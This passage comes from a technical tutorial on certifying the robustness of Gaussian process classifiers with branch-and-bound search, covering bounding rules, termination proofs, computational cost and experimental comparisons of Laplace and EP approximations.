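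Smith and colleagues had the same difficulty with an attack that sets the most influential pixels to their extreme values. It often moved the image so far from the training data that the latent mean returned to its prior value, and the attack could not produce a confident mistake. They still chose the coordinate with the largest gradient, but searched its whole axis for the best value. In the two-point example, this search over [−0.1, 3.1] would find the left-hand end that GPFGS missed.

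The comparison with GPFGS is also uneven, because the attack tests one input per region, while the branch-and-bound search tests four in every box it creates. Local descent from several starting inputs would be a stronger baseline, but neither Blaas and colleagues nor Patanè and colleagues tried it. It might have found the same misclassified inputs, but if it had found none, the bounds would still have been needed to show whether any existed.

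## Splitting the region: the branch-and-bound search and why it ends

Over the entire region [0.5, 2.5], the relaxations and candidate points put π_min between 0.537 and 0.549, which doesn't settle whether the probability stays above 0.54. Branch and bound narrows the gap by splitting the region into smaller boxes, which usually have tighter bounds.

### The algorithm

The following steps, based on the algorithm that Blaas and colleagues and Patanè and colleagues use, estimate π_min(T) to within a tolerance ε. L and U are the proved lower and upper bounds on π_min(T). A box is open while it may still need splitting, and closed once its own bounds are close enough.

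1. Put T on the list of open boxes with a lower bound of 0. Set L = 0 and U = 1.
2. Take the open box R with the lowest lower bound.
3. Bound the latent mean and variance over R and apply the corner rule. If the result is higher than R's current lower bound, replace that bound with it.
4. Evaluate the classifier at the candidate points in R. If the smallest value is below U, lower U to that value.
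5. If the smallest value found in R is at most ε above R's lower bound, close R. Otherwise, split R into two halves and put both on the list with R's lower bound.
6. Set L to the lowest lower bound among all boxes, open and closed. Stop if U − L ≤ ε, and otherwise return to step 2.

Each half can start with R's lower bound because every input in the half is also in R. The published algorithm also passes on R's upper bound, but only as a placeholder. In the example, the classifier gives 0.549 at one input in the whole region, but its minimum over the left half is 0.590, so 0.549 is not a valid upper bound on that half's minimum.

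Step 2 takes the box with the lowest lower bound because L cannot rise until that box's bound improves. Patanè and colleagues describe the search as depth-first, but under this rule it can jump between distant parts of the region.

Step 6 must include the closed boxes. The published algorithm removes a box from the list to process it, puts back only the halves, and then defines L as the minimum over the list. Taken literally, this ignores every closed box. Suppose ε = 0.01 in the example. The gap on the whole region is 0.011, so the search splits it at the midpoint, 1.5. The right half has a lower bound of 0.542 and contains an input with probability 0.549, so it closes. The left half has a lower bound of 0.589. Without the right half, L would be 0.589, which is above the true minimum. Including it gives L = 0.542, which proves that the probability stays above 0.54.

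The value 0.542 uses the better of two bounds on the latent mean. On the right half, the straight-line bound is 0.141, while constant bounds on the kernel values give 0.149. The true minimum is 0.171. The kernel value for the training point at −1 is never above 0.044 on this half, so the constant bound loses little by taking it at the wrong input, and the midpoint tangent loses more. With the straight-line bound alone, the lower bound on the probability would exceed 0.54 by only about 0.00003. The constant bound takes almost no extra computation, so it is worth computing both and keeping the higher. For boxes at the right-hand end, the straight-line bound becomes the better one again once the width shrinks to about 0.06.

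Further splits bring L closer to U:

| Splits | Boxes bounded | L | U | Gap before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.537 | 0.549 | 0.011 |
| At 1.5 | 3 | 0.542 | 0.549 | 0.006 |
| At 1.5 and 2 | 5 | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.001 |
| At 1.5, 2 and 2.25 | 7 | 0.548 | 0.549 | 0.0004 |

To estimate π_max(T), the search reverses the roles of the bounds. It selects the box with the highest upper bound and uses the candidate points to raise the lower bound on π_max(T).

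### Boxes that can be discarded

A box whose lower bound is above U cannot contain the minimum, because the search has already found a lower probability elsewhere. The search can discard such a box and leave its lower bound out of L. In the example, it can discard the left half as soon as it computes that half's lower bound, 0.589. The remaining boxes always contain every input where the probability is lowest. After three splits, only [2.25, 2.5] is left.

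Boyd, Ghosh and Magnani (2003), in *Branch and Bound Methods*, point out that discarding boxes saves memory but is not needed for the search to end. In their five-variable example from control theory, the search discarded nothing for about the first 100 steps. After about 1,000 steps it had discarded 82% of the region's volume and the gap was 0.0155. Reducing the gap to 0.001 took roughly another 1,000 steps.

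Tang and colleagues also discard any box whose lower bound is at least U − ε. These boxes may contain the minimum, so the proved lower bound is the smaller of U − ε and the lowest bound among the remaining boxes. With ε = 0.01, this rule would discard the right half in the example and leave a proved bound of only 0.539, so the user would lose the proof for 0.54 that the search had already found.

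### Estimating the range or deciding a threshold

The rule in step 6 suits a user who wants to know the value of π_min(T). A user who only wants to know whether the probability stays above a threshold p can stop earlier, as soon as one of these happens:

- L rises above p, which proves the claim.
- The classifier gives a probability of p or less at some input in T, which refutes it.

The same search can do either job. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes both uses for neural networks. In that setting, a small gap between the best value found and the lowest remaining bound certifies that the value is close to optimal.

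A lower bound below p does not refute the claim. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls a counterexample spurious if it violates the property in the relaxation but not in the real model. The relaxation's value of 0.537 at x = 2.5 is spurious, so the search has to split the region.

When testing a threshold p, the search can discard any box whose lower bound is above p, even if that bound is below U. It should not close a box just because its gap is at most ε, since p may lie inside the gap. In the example with ε = 0.02, the range rule stops at the first box, while the threshold rule continues and proves the claim after one split.

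If the claim is true, the search has to split every box whose lower bound is p or less. The order in which it examines the boxes therefore does not change how many it examines, provided the splits do not depend on that order. If the claim is false, the search can find a counterexample much sooner with a good order.

#### When the minimum is close to the threshold

If π_min(T) is above p by 0.001, any box with a gap below 0.001 has a lower bound above p. If π_min(T) is below p by 0.001, the search finds a counterexample once the gap on the box containing the minimum is below 0.001. The search therefore settles the question in either case if it can make the gaps small enough.

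If π_min(T) equals p, the claim is false, but the search may never show it. L cannot rise above p, and the only counterexamples are the inputs where the probability is exactly p. The search finds one if the minimum is at a candidate point, such as the end of the interval at x = 2.5. If the minimum is inside the region, the candidate points may approach it without reaching it. Rounding errors also make exact equality impossible to confirm with ordinary computer arithmetic.

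A practical solution is to add a small tolerance ε to the threshold rule and report the claim as undecided if U − L ≤ ε while p is still between L and U. With p = 0.5485 and ε = 0.001, the search in the example stops this way after three splits. The user then knows that π_min(T) is within 0.001 of the threshold.

### Which side to split, and where

With several coordinates, the search needs a rule for which side of a box to split. Patanè and colleagues choose a coordinate at random and cut the box at the midpoint of that side. Tang and colleagues cut the longest side in half, which stops boxes from becoming long and thin.

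Halving a side hardly changes the bounds if the kernel has a small weight θ_j on that coordinate, even if that side is the longest. For the squared-exponential kernel, multiplying each side's width by √θ_j before comparing them accounts for these weights.

The choice of which coordinate to split can change the number of boxes enormously. Suppose only one of ten coordinates affects the bounds, and that side must be cut to an eighth of its original width in every box. Splitting only that coordinate gives 8 boxes. Splitting the ten coordinates in turn takes 21 to 30 rounds of halving, depending on where the important coordinate comes in the order. That gives about 2 million to 1 billion boxes.

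Neural network verifiers often estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound. Many of them split the range of a neuron's value instead of the input region, a distinction that *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, GenBaB, which saves linear bounds from the first verification attempt and uses them to estimate the new bound after each split without recomputing everything.

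GenBaB also chooses where to cut. For each kind of nonlinear function, it finds the cut that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides, and stores the answers in a table. Shi and colleagues tested these changes on 100 image classification problems for a small network with sine activations. A basic search, which used an older scoring rule and cut at midpoints, verified 9. The new estimates raised this to 56, and adding the new cutting points raised it to 60. But on the largest network with GeLU activations, the basic search and the full method both verified 39.

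Another approach takes more computation: it tries several splits before choosing one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a rule called FSB, which picks a few promising neurons with a simple score, simulates one split for each, and then chooses one to split.

A similar test could choose which input coordinate to split in a Gaussian process classifier, which has no neurons. The user could halve the box along each coordinate in turn, compute the mean bound on both halves, and choose the coordinate for which the lower of the two bounds is highest. For d coordinates, this requires computing 2d mean bounds but not solving any of the slower variance programmes. It would ignore improvements in the variance bound, which matter at thresholds other than one half. Neither Blaas and colleagues nor Patanè and colleagues tested such a rule.

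The cutting point matters in the example too. Cutting the region at 2 instead of 1.5 gives lower bounds of about 0.585 on the left and 0.547 on the right, so one split achieves what took two splits at midpoints.

If the search chooses which side to split only by estimated gain, it could leave some coordinate unsplit forever. One safeguard is to choose only among sides at least a quarter as long as the longest. Halving one of these leaves it at least an eighth as long as the longest, so the boxes cannot become arbitrarily thin relative to their longest side.

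### Why the search ends

Patanè and colleagues rely on a convergence result that Balakrishnan, Boyd and Balemi published in 1991. It has two conditions on the bounds:

- The lower and upper bounds are valid on every box.
- For any ε > 0, there is a size r such that the gap is at most ε on every box with a diameter of at most r, wherever the box is in T.

The corner rule and the candidate points satisfy the first condition. The second condition requires the bounds on the latent mean and variance to approach the true values as the box shrinks. Blaas and colleagues assume in their proof that the mean and variance are Lipschitz continuous, which limits how fast they can change. Patanè and colleagues instead assume that the latent bounds converge, and prove that their relaxations satisfy this assumption.

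Both proofs then use the bound that divides the latent line into M = ⌈2/ε⌉ intervals, with the link function rising equally across each. The gap on a box is at most

1/M + D₁ + … + D_M.

Here D_i is the probability that the latent value falls in interval i at the evaluated input, minus the smallest such probability that the latent bounds allow. The first term is at most ε/2. Since M is fixed and each D_i approaches zero as the box shrinks, the sum of the D_i is also at most ε/2 when the box is small enough. For ε = 0.01, M is 200, so a bound of 0.000025 on each D_i suffices.

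The corner rule is at least as tight as the interval bound, so it converges too.

The probit link also allows a more direct argument. With λ = 1, the class probability changes by at most 0.40 per unit of latent mean and 0.121 per unit of latent variance. So if the bounds on the mean are 0.015 apart and the bounds on the variance are 0.03 apart, the gap on the box is below 0.01.

How quickly the gap shrinks depends on the type of bound. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) compares a bound based only on a function's steepest slope with one that also uses the gradient at the centre of the box. The gap is proportional to the size of the box for the slope bound and to the square of the size for the gradient bound. For the squared-exponential kernel, the gap for the straight-line bounds on the latent mean also shrinks with the square of the size.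 The corner rule can lose this faster rate because it may combine a mean and a variance from different inputs, which adds an error proportional only to the size of the box. When the threshold is one half, the variance does not matter, so the faster rate remains.

These conditions ensure that small boxes have small gaps, but the splitting rule must also make the boxes small. If the search always halves the longest side, every box reaches a diameter of r or less after a limited number of splits, and then step 5 closes it, so the search creates only finitely many boxes. Once all are closed, each box's lower bound is within ε of a value that the classifier takes in that box. U is no higher than that value, so each lower bound is at least U − ε. Therefore U − L ≤ ε, and the search stops.

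Boyd and colleagues prove the same result using volume. After many splits, at least one box must have a small volume. Halving the longest side keeps the ratio of the longest side to the shortest at no more than 2, or the ratio in T if that is larger, so a small-volume box must also have short sides. The box it came from was at most twice as large, so it already had a gap of at most ε. The search split that box because its lower bound equaled L, so U − L was already at most ε and the search should have stopped.

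The limit on the number of boxes can be very large, and in the worst case the search is no better than a uniform grid. If T has five coordinates, each of width 1, and the gap is small enough once every side is at most 0.2, repeated halving may go down to sides of 1/8 and produce 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes.

### Random splitting can run forever

The proof by Boyd and colleagues covers halving the longest side and splitting the coordinates in turn, but not the random choice that Patanè and colleagues use, because a random rule can leave one side unsplit while the others become very short.

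The search can waste splits on coordinates that have no effect on the classifier. Suppose we add such coordinates to the two-point example, making d in total, and the claim is still that the probability stays above 0.54. A box that covers the whole interval [0.5, 2.5] in the original coordinate has a lower bound of 0.537, which is too low to prove the claim. Halving that coordinate gives lower bounds of 0.589 and 0.542, which prove the claim on both halves. Halving any other coordinate gives two boxes with the same lower bound of 0.537.

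If the search chooses the coordinate for each box independently, the number of unsettled boxes falls by one with probability 1/d and rises by one otherwise. Let q be the probability that the search ever finishes from one unsettled box. After a useless split, it has to finish on both halves, so

q = 1/d + (1 − 1/d)q².

The probability of finishing, q, is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. With two coordinates, q = 1, although the expected number of boxes is infinite. With d ≥ 3 coordinates, q = 1/(d − 1), so the search has a one in two chance of proving the claim with three coordinates and a one in ten chance with eleven.

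Along any single sequence of boxes, each half of the one before, a random rule will eventually split every coordinate with probability one. But the number of such sequences doubles with every round of splitting, and the important coordinate can remain unsplit forever along some of them. Tang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the boxes shrink to a point along every infinite sequence.

The example is deliberately unfavourable. In many real problems, several coordinates affect the bounds and the search can discard many boxes early. Still, there is little reason to accept the risk, because the user can simply split the longest side, or shuffle the coordinates and split each one once before shuffling again. The second option keeps some of the randomness and still guarantees that every side shrinks.

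### Stopping early

The bounds L ≤ π_min(T) ≤ U hold after every step, whatever splitting rule the user chooses, so a user who runs out of time can stop the search and keep the current bounds. Each half starts with the lower bound of the box it came from, so L never falls and more computing time cannot make the result worse.

An early result may be enough to prove a weaker claim. In the example, L = 0.537 after the first box, which proves that the probability stays above 0.53.

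The boxes can also give a partial certificate. Suppose the threshold is 0.545 and the user stops after the first split. The lower bound of 0.542 on the right half is too low, but the bound of 0.589 on the left half proves the claim for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. The user can report the left half as certified and the right half as undecided, or return to the right half later without repeating the work on the left.

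## Running time and how to reduce it

The running time of the search is roughly the number of boxes multiplied by the time to bound each one. The time per box depends mostly on the number of training points, N. The number of boxes depends mostly on how many of the d input coordinates vary, which can be far fewer than d.

### The cost of one box

Bounding the latent mean takes little computation. Patanè and colleagues report that maximising the parabolas takes on the order of N + d operations for the squared-exponential kernel. But each parabola's coefficients are sums over the training points, so a direct implementation takes on the order of Nd operations. Coordinates that stay fixed contribute constants, which the user can compute once for the whole search.

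The upper bound on the variance takes much more computation. Its quadratic programme has d + 2N + Nd variables, and the solving time grows with the cube of that number. With 1,000 training points and ten coordinates, there are 12,010 variables. Blaas and colleagues use a smaller version whose only variables are the d coordinates and the N kernel values. This reduces the number of variables to 1,010 and the estimated solving time by a factor of about 1,700. For the squared-exponential kernel, the smaller version need not give a looser bound. The kernel falls as φ rises, so substituting the lines for φ into the lines for the kernel value gives the same limits on each kernel value.

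Computing the lower bound on the variance requires solving 2N + 1 linear programmes for N training points, or 2,001 for 1,000 points. Patanè and colleagues cite an algorithm that solves a linear programme with n variables in on the order of n^2.5 log n operations.

| Bound | Calculation | Effect of doubling N, with d fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Latent mean | One parabola per coordinate | 2 times the work |
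| Largest latent variance | One quadratic programme | About 8 times |
| Smallest latent variance | 2N + 1 linear programmes | More than 11 times |

These are growth rates from theory, and the times of actual solvers can differ. The corner rule adds almost nothing to any of them.

### The number of boxes

Halving every side of a box in which k coordinates vary gives 2^k smaller boxes. If the gap between the bounds shrinks only in proportion to the sides, halving the tolerance can multiply the number of boxes by 32 when five coordinates vary and by 1,024 when ten do. Doubling the width of the region has the same effect.

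The search usually needs fewer boxes than this, because it only splits those that might still contain the minimum. Suppose the minimum is inside the region and the probability rises around it with the square of the distance. If the lower bound on a box of side h is too low by an amount proportional to h, the search has to split the box only if it lies within about √h of the minimum. With k coordinates, roughly (√h/h)^k = h^(−k/2) boxes fit within that distance. Halving the tolerance with ten coordinates then multiplies their number by 32 instead of 1,024.

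When the threshold is one half, only the latent mean matters, and the error in its bound shrinks with h². The unsettled boxes then lie within a distance proportional to h, so the number of them stops growing as the boxes get smaller, though it still grows exponentially with k.

### The 2020 measurements

Blaas and colleagues timed the search on a MacBook Pro with a 2.5 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory. They computed π_max for the first 50 test images in a set of handwritten 3s and 8s, which they had reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They used SIFT to choose the pixels that could vary.

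One experiment increased the number of varying pixels from 1 to 10, with the tolerance fixed at 0.025. With a half-width γ of 0.25, so each pixel could vary over up to half its range, the average time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds beyond seven pixels. With γ = 0.125, the search took only a few seconds at ten pixels. At ten pixels, the wider region has 1,024 times the volume of the narrower one, so the time grew by much less than the worst case.

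In the other experiment, five pixels varied and the tolerance ranged from 0.005 to 0.025. Smaller tolerances took longer, but at 0.01 the average time was still under 2 seconds for the larger half-width. Blaas and colleagues thought users would seldom need a tolerance below 0.01, though a claim with a smaller margin may need one.

These times seem too short for the method as published. The binary classifiers in the same paper had 1,000 training points, so each full set of variance bounds requires 2,001 linear programmes. Even if the search stopped after one box, an average of under 2 seconds would leave about a millisecond for each programme. The implementation probably skipped or simplified most of them, but the paper does not explain how. It also gives no counts of boxes and reports only average times, so a few images could have taken much longer.

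Computers have become faster since 2020, but if each extra pixel triples the running time, a computer nine times as fast can handle only two more pixels.

### Savings that keep the guarantee

The published algorithm computes both variance bounds on every box, although the corner rule uses only one of them for each probability bound. The user can therefore bound the mean first and then solve only the variance problem that the rule uses.

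The linear programmes are unnecessary for proving that a probability stays above a threshold of one half or more. If μ_L is positive, the rule uses Σ_U, which does not require them. If μ_L is zero or negative, the bound on the probability is at most one half whatever the variance, so the search must split the box anyway. The same holds, with the signs reversed, for proving that a probability stays below a threshold of one half or less. Skipping the programmes loses only the candidate point that the last one would have produced.

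The quadratic programme is often avoidable too. The user can try the prior variance as the upper bound first and solve the programme only if the result is too low. In the two-point example, this proves that the probability stays above 0.54 without any variance programme. After one split at 1.5, the bounds on the mean are 0.295 on the left half and 0.149 on the right. With the prior variance of 1, they give

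Φ(0.295/√2) ≈ 0.583 and Φ(0.149/√2) ≈ 0.542.

A variance bound for a box also holds for both of its halves, so the search can reuse it and solve a new programme only when the old bound leaves a box undecided. Reusing bounds may lead to some extra splits, because an old bound is looser than a new one. The search can also process separate boxes, and most of the linear programmes within a box, in parallel.

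### Savings that give something up

Stopping at the threshold doesn't find the value of π_min, but it can require far fewer boxes. If the true minimum is 0.1 above the threshold, a gap below 0.1 is enough, while a search for the minimum might use a tolerance of 0.025. If the gap is proportional to the boxes' side lengths, the boxes can be four times as wide. With ten coordinates, this reduces the number of boxes by a factor of up to 4¹⁰, or about a million.

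A looser tolerance reduces running time similarly when the user wants the range itself, but the reported range is wider and may not settle a claim the user thinks of later.

Letting fewer coordinates vary reduces the exponent k, which a better solver cannot do. However, the certificate then holds only while the other coordinates stay fixed, such as the other 186 pixels when ten vary in a 14 × 14 image. If some coordinates have little effect on the classifier, the user can instead let them vary but never split them. The certificate still covers changes to them, but the bounds may be too loose to prove the claim.

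#### Sparse approximations

A sparse approximation summarises the training data through a smaller set of inputs, called inducing points. The latent mean and variance keep the same form, but their sums run over the inducing points instead of all the training points. Patanè and colleagues trained sparse classifiers on up to 7,500 images using 100 to 500 inducing points.

A sparse model with 500 inducing points in place of 7,500 training points reduces the work for each mean bound to about a fifteenth. The number of linear programmes falls from 15,001 to 1,001, and the estimated work for the quadratic programme, which grows with the cube of the number of points, falls by a factor of about 3,400. Patanè and colleagues report that sparse models can reduce the time significantly, but give no timings. Sparse models reduce the work per box, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with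 the number of varying coordinates.

The certificate applies to the sparse model, which may give different probabilities from the full one. This is enough if the sparse model is the one deployed, but a user who deploys the full model would also need a proved bound on the difference between their probabilities.

### PALM-Mean

Tang and colleagues developed PALM-Mean, a branch-and-bound method for minimising the posterior mean of a regression model. It takes longer on each box than the straight-line method does, but gives a much tighter bound. Its main idea is that only some training points have much influence within any one box.

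The method multiplies the absolute value of each training point's weight by the largest value its kernel takes in the box. If the product is below 0.01, the method bounds that point's contribution by a constant, using the nearest and farthest distances to the box. In the two-point example, the training point at −1 falls below this limit on [2, 2.5], where its contribution to the mean varies by less than 0.005. With 500 points below the limit, the bound could be too low by as much as 5, although this error disappears as the boxes shrink.

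For the remaining training points, the method divides the range of distances into segments, six in the experiments. On each segment, it bounds the kernel from above by a chord and from below by the higher of the tangents at the segment's two ends. It also keeps the exact quadratic relation between each distance and x, whereas the variance programmes replace it with straight lines. The resulting problem is non-convex and includes binary variables that select the segments, so it needs a solver that can handle both, such as Gurobi. The method covers the squared-exponential kernel and the Matérn kernels of order 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2.

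#### Benchmarks

Tang and colleagues used the general-purpose solvers SCIP, MAiNGO and BARON for comparison. Each run stopped when the gap in the mean met an absolute tolerance of 0.1 or a relative tolerance of 1%, or when the run reached a time limit.

To measure how running time scales with the training data, the solvers were tested on models fitted to a two-dimensional function with many local minima, using 100 to 1,500 training points. On one core, PALM-Mean solved every instance within ten minutes. SCIP solved nearly all instances with up to 1,000 points, but its success rate dropped sharply at 1,500. On a six-dimensional function, PALM-Mean with 16 cores solved nearly all instances with up to 500 training points and a large majority at 600. The other solvers' success rates fell much faster.

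The chemical reaction and 3D-printing models show where the saving comes from:

| Model | Solver | Cores | Boxes | Seconds | Reached the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction, 78 points | PALM-Mean | 16 | 110 | 15.4 | Yes |
| | PALM-Mean | 1 | 110 | 33.5 | Yes |
| | SCIP | 1 | 66,222 | 106.9 | Yes |
| 3D printing, 100 points | PALM-Mean | 16 | 4,423 | 1,074 | Yes |
| | PALM-Mean | 1 | 3,163 | 3,600 | No |
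| | SCIP | 1 | 523,427 | 1,735 | Yes |

MAiNGO and BARON reached the time limit on both models. In *Scalable Global Optimization of Gaussian Processes Using a Specialized Branch-and-Bound Algorithm*, Tang, Tsay and Paulson (2024) had already reported searches with at least 100 times fewer boxes in many tests with 4 to 10 dimensions.

A method that processes fewer boxes can still take longer. On the reaction model, PALM-Mean with one core took about 0.3 seconds per box, while SCIP took less than 0.002. On the 3D-printing model, SCIP finished in half an hour on one core, but PALM-Mean on one core still had a gap of 0.19 after an hour. PALM-Mean needed 16 cores to outperform SCIP on that model.

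#### Use for classification

For a two-class model with a threshold of one half, PALM-Mean is enough. At other thresholds, it could supply μ_L and μ_U for each box, but the variance bounds would have to come from another method. In the two-point example, its segments would give the true minimum of the mean over the whole region, which would prove the claim for 0.54 without splitting, even with the prior variance as the variance bound. The benefit would be smaller where the variance bound causes most of the gap. Tang and colleagues leave bounding the variance to future work, and warn that the variance's double sum over products of kernel values could make the lower-bounding problem very slow to solve.

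The benchmark tolerance is also loose for this purpose. Under the probit link with λ = 1, an error of 0.1 in the latent mean can change the class probability by up to 0.04. A classification search with a tolerance of 0.01 would need tighter mean bounds, so it would take longer than these benchmarks suggest.

### Software

The public code for Blaas and colleagues' method is a Matlab package, *check GPclass*. Its instructions list Matlab 2016a or later, the GPML toolbox for two-class models, GPstuff for models with more classes, and Matlab's optimisation toolbox for the quadratic programmes. A parallel toolbox is optional. Scripts reproduce the 2020 experiments on the synthetic, spam and MNIST data, but users have to download and format the last two datasets themselves.

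Patanè and colleagues point to the same code, although its instructions do not cover their Fashion-MNIST or sparse-model experiments. The code is closer to a record of the 2020 experiments than to a general library, so a user with a different model will probably need to adapt it. Tang and colleagues have published code for PALM-Mean, which handles regression models.

Anyone who adapts the code or writes a new implementation should test it on a small model first, especially since the papers contain sign errors. In one or two dimensions, the user can evaluate the classifier on a fine grid and check that every value falls within the computed bounds. Doing the same check on the latent mean and variance helps locate any error.

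## What the bounds showed on trained classifiers

Blaas and colleagues (2020) and Patanè and colleagues (2022) used the search to measure how far a small change to an input can move a trained classifier's class probability, and whether that depends on the training method.

### The classifiers

The models used the squared-exponential kernel. Training set its hyper-parameters (the prior variance and length-scales) by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the training labels. Each two-class model had 1,000 training points.

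| Data set | Classes | Inputs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic2D | Two clouds of points | 2 | 98% |
| SPAM | Spam, legitimate email | 11 | About 93% |
| MNIST38 | Handwritten 3, 8 | 196 pixels | About 98% |
| MNIST358 | Handwritten 3, 5, 8 | 196 pixels | About 93% |
| F-MNIST-TS | T-shirt, shirt | 196 pixels | 90% |
| F-MNIST-TSP | T-shirt, shirt, pullover | 196 pixels | 85% |

The SPAM data originally had 57 features for each of 4,601 emails. Patanè and colleagues repeatedly trained a simpler linear classifier and dropped the least relevant features until test accuracy began to fall. The 11 remaining features include the frequency of the word "free" and the share of dollar signs. Because they used test accuracy to decide when to stop, the 93% accuracy may be slightly optimistic.

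The accuracy on Synthetic2D is oddly low. The trained model misclassified about four of 200 points, whereas a straight line halfway between the two clouds would misclassify only about one in 5,000, because the clouds have standard deviation 1 and centres at (5, 0) and (0, 5) before rescaling.

### The width of the probability range

Both papers measure robustness by the width of the probability range around a test point,

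δ = π_max(T) − π_min(T),

where a smaller δ means a more robust prediction. They computed it at 50 randomly chosen test points per data set, and the 2022 comparison used boxes of half-width γ = 0.1. Patanè and colleagues subtract the proved lower bound on π_min from the proved upper bound on π_max. With a tolerance of 0.01, the result can be up to 0.02 larger than the true width. In the two-point example on [0.5, 2.5], the true δ is 0.094, and the bounds before any splitting give 0.115.

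The widths are not comparable between data sets because every input could vary on Synthetic2D and SPAM, but only the pixels in the most influential patches found by SIFT could vary on the images. This restriction makes δ smaller for the images.

### Laplace against expectation propagation

Classifiers trained with EP had consistently narrower ranges than those trained with the Laplace approximation. The ranges were about a fifth as wide on Synthetic2D and MNIST38, and the difference was smallest on SPAM.

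To see whether this was related to the quality of the approximation, Blaas and colleagues compared both methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC draws samples from the posterior itself instead of fitting a Gaussian to it. It is slow, but long runs are accurate enough to serve as a reference. The paper gives the average distance of each approximation from HMC without saying which distance it used:

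| Data set | Laplace to HMC | EP to HMC | Width of EP's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic2D | 1.04 | 0.14 | About a fifth of Laplace's |
| SPAM | 0.35 | 0.32 | Closest to Laplace's |
| MNIST38 | 0.52 | 0.32 | About a fifth of Laplace's |

EP was closer to HMC on all three data sets, and its advantage was smallest on SPAM, where the ranges also differed least. In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Patanè and colleagues write only that the results "suggest" that robustness increases with accurate posterior estimation.

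The sizes of the differences fit this conclusion less well. Laplace's distance from HMC was more than seven times EP's on Synthetic2D and only 1.6 times on MNIST38, but the ranges differed by about the same factor on both. Three data sets with two approximations each are also too few to establish a general relationship. Neither paper reports retraining the models on different samples, so the results show how δ varies across the 50 test points but not how much the comparison would change between training runs.

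Longer hyper-parameter optimisation also narrowed the ranges. δ fell as the number of epochs (evaluations of the marginal likelihood) rose from 10 to 40 to 100. Patanè and colleagues found the same trend in a regression model of water quality with 16 inputs and 14 outputs. They contrast this with neural networks, where more accurate models have often been less robust. This finding is separate from the comparison with HMC, because optimising the hyper-parameters changes the model itself, not how accurately a method approximates its posterior.

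### Narrow ranges and stable decisions

As in the two-point example near x = 0, the predicted class can change within a narrow probability range. The width also depends on how confident the classifier is. Under the probit link, π = Φ(g) with g = μ/√(λ⁻² + Σ). Multiplying g by a positive constant leaves the predicted class the same at every input, but it can change δ enormously. Suppose g runs from 1 to 2 over one region and from −0.5 to 0.5 over another:

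| g multiplied by | δ where the class stays the same | δ where the class changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.383 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.866 |

In the first row, both ranges are narrow because the probabilities are all close to 0.5. In the last row, the first range is narrow because the probabilities are all close to 1. All three classifiers make the same decisions.

EP's narrower ranges could therefore come partly from its greater confidence. Kuss and Rasmussen, in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, compared the two methods on handwritten 3s and 5s and found almost the same test error, 2.21% for EP and 2.27% for Laplace. But for one training digit, EP gave the wrong class a probability below 0.1%, while Laplace gave it about 18%. Suppose a change to that image halves g in both models, moving each halfway to the class boundary. Laplace's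 probability then rises from 0.18 to 0.32, while EP's rises less than half as much, from about 0.001 to 0.06.

An accurate classifier can also have the opposite problem, giving probabilities too close to 0.5. At one setting of the hyper-parameters, Nickisch and Rasmussen found that a Laplace classifier made only 16 errors on the test digits, but its predictions carried 0.25 bits of information out of a possible 1. A classifier that always gave the correct class a probability of 0.59 would carry about as much information.

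The comparison between Laplace and EP may also reflect different hyper-parameters. Kuss and Rasmussen found that the two methods estimate the marginal likelihood differently, so maximising it leads to different kernels. Using the same hyper-parameters for both methods would separate the effect of the approximation from that of the kernel.

A further test could use variational bounding to check whether accuracy or confidence narrows the ranges. Nickisch and Rasmussen also studied this method, which approximates the posterior less accurately than EP and gives overconfident probabilities. Its ranges should be wider than EP's if accuracy narrows them, but narrower than EP's at inputs far from the class boundary if confidence does. Blaas et al. and Patanè et al. tested only Laplace and EP.

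The largest γ for which the predicted class provably stays the same also measures the decision's stability directly. Both papers tracked class changes as γ grew, but only at the four inputs on which they tested GPFGS, which are too few to show whether EP's decisions are more stable than Laplace's. Patanè and colleagues tried a second attack on those inputs, adapted from Carlini and Wagner's attack on neural networks, and report that it also often underestimated the worst case.

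Patanè and colleagues also connect their results to a theoretical argument that very large Bayesian neural networks, which average over many settings of their weights, become robust to attacks in the limit. Gaussian processes are a limiting case of such networks. However, a result about the limit does not determine which of two approximations is more robust when a classifier has 1,000 training points. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025) returns to neural networks.

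### Sparse models

Sparse approximations provide another test, because adding inducing points usually brings the sparse posterior closer to the full one. Patanè and colleagues trained sparse classifiers with EP on MNIST38 and F-MNIST-TS, using 250 to 7,500 training points. They picked 100 to 500 of these at random as inducing points. They then measured δ at 50 test points with γ = 0.15, again varying only the most relevant pixels.

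They compared three approximations, which differ in how they treat the part of the latent function that the inducing points cannot explain:

- The deterministic training conditional (DTC) ignores this part at the training points.
- The fully independent conditional (FIC) keeps its variance at each training point but ignores the correlations between points.
- The variational approximation (VAR) penalises the unexplained variance during training.

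| Approximation | Effect of more training points on the ranges |
|---|---|
| FIC | Generally narrower |
| VAR | Generally narrower, until numerical problems began |
| DTC | Slightly wider on MNIST38, about the same on F-MNIST-TS |

With VAR, the EP calculations became unstable above 2,500 training points, so Patanè and colleagues had to increase the jitter, a small constant added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix for numerical stability. This made δ more variable and the models less robust, so the results for the largest VAR models partly reflect the increased jitter.

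The number of inducing points had little effect on δ. This counts against the simple claim that a more accurate posterior makes a classifier more robust, although 100 inducing points may already have been enough for these tasks. Adding training points, by contrast, changes the full posterior that the sparse model approximates, so the narrower ranges under FIC and VAR are evidence for the value of more data. Accuracy generally rose with more training or inducing points, by about 2% on MNIST38 and 6% on F-MNIST-TS.

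### Measuring the influence of each feature

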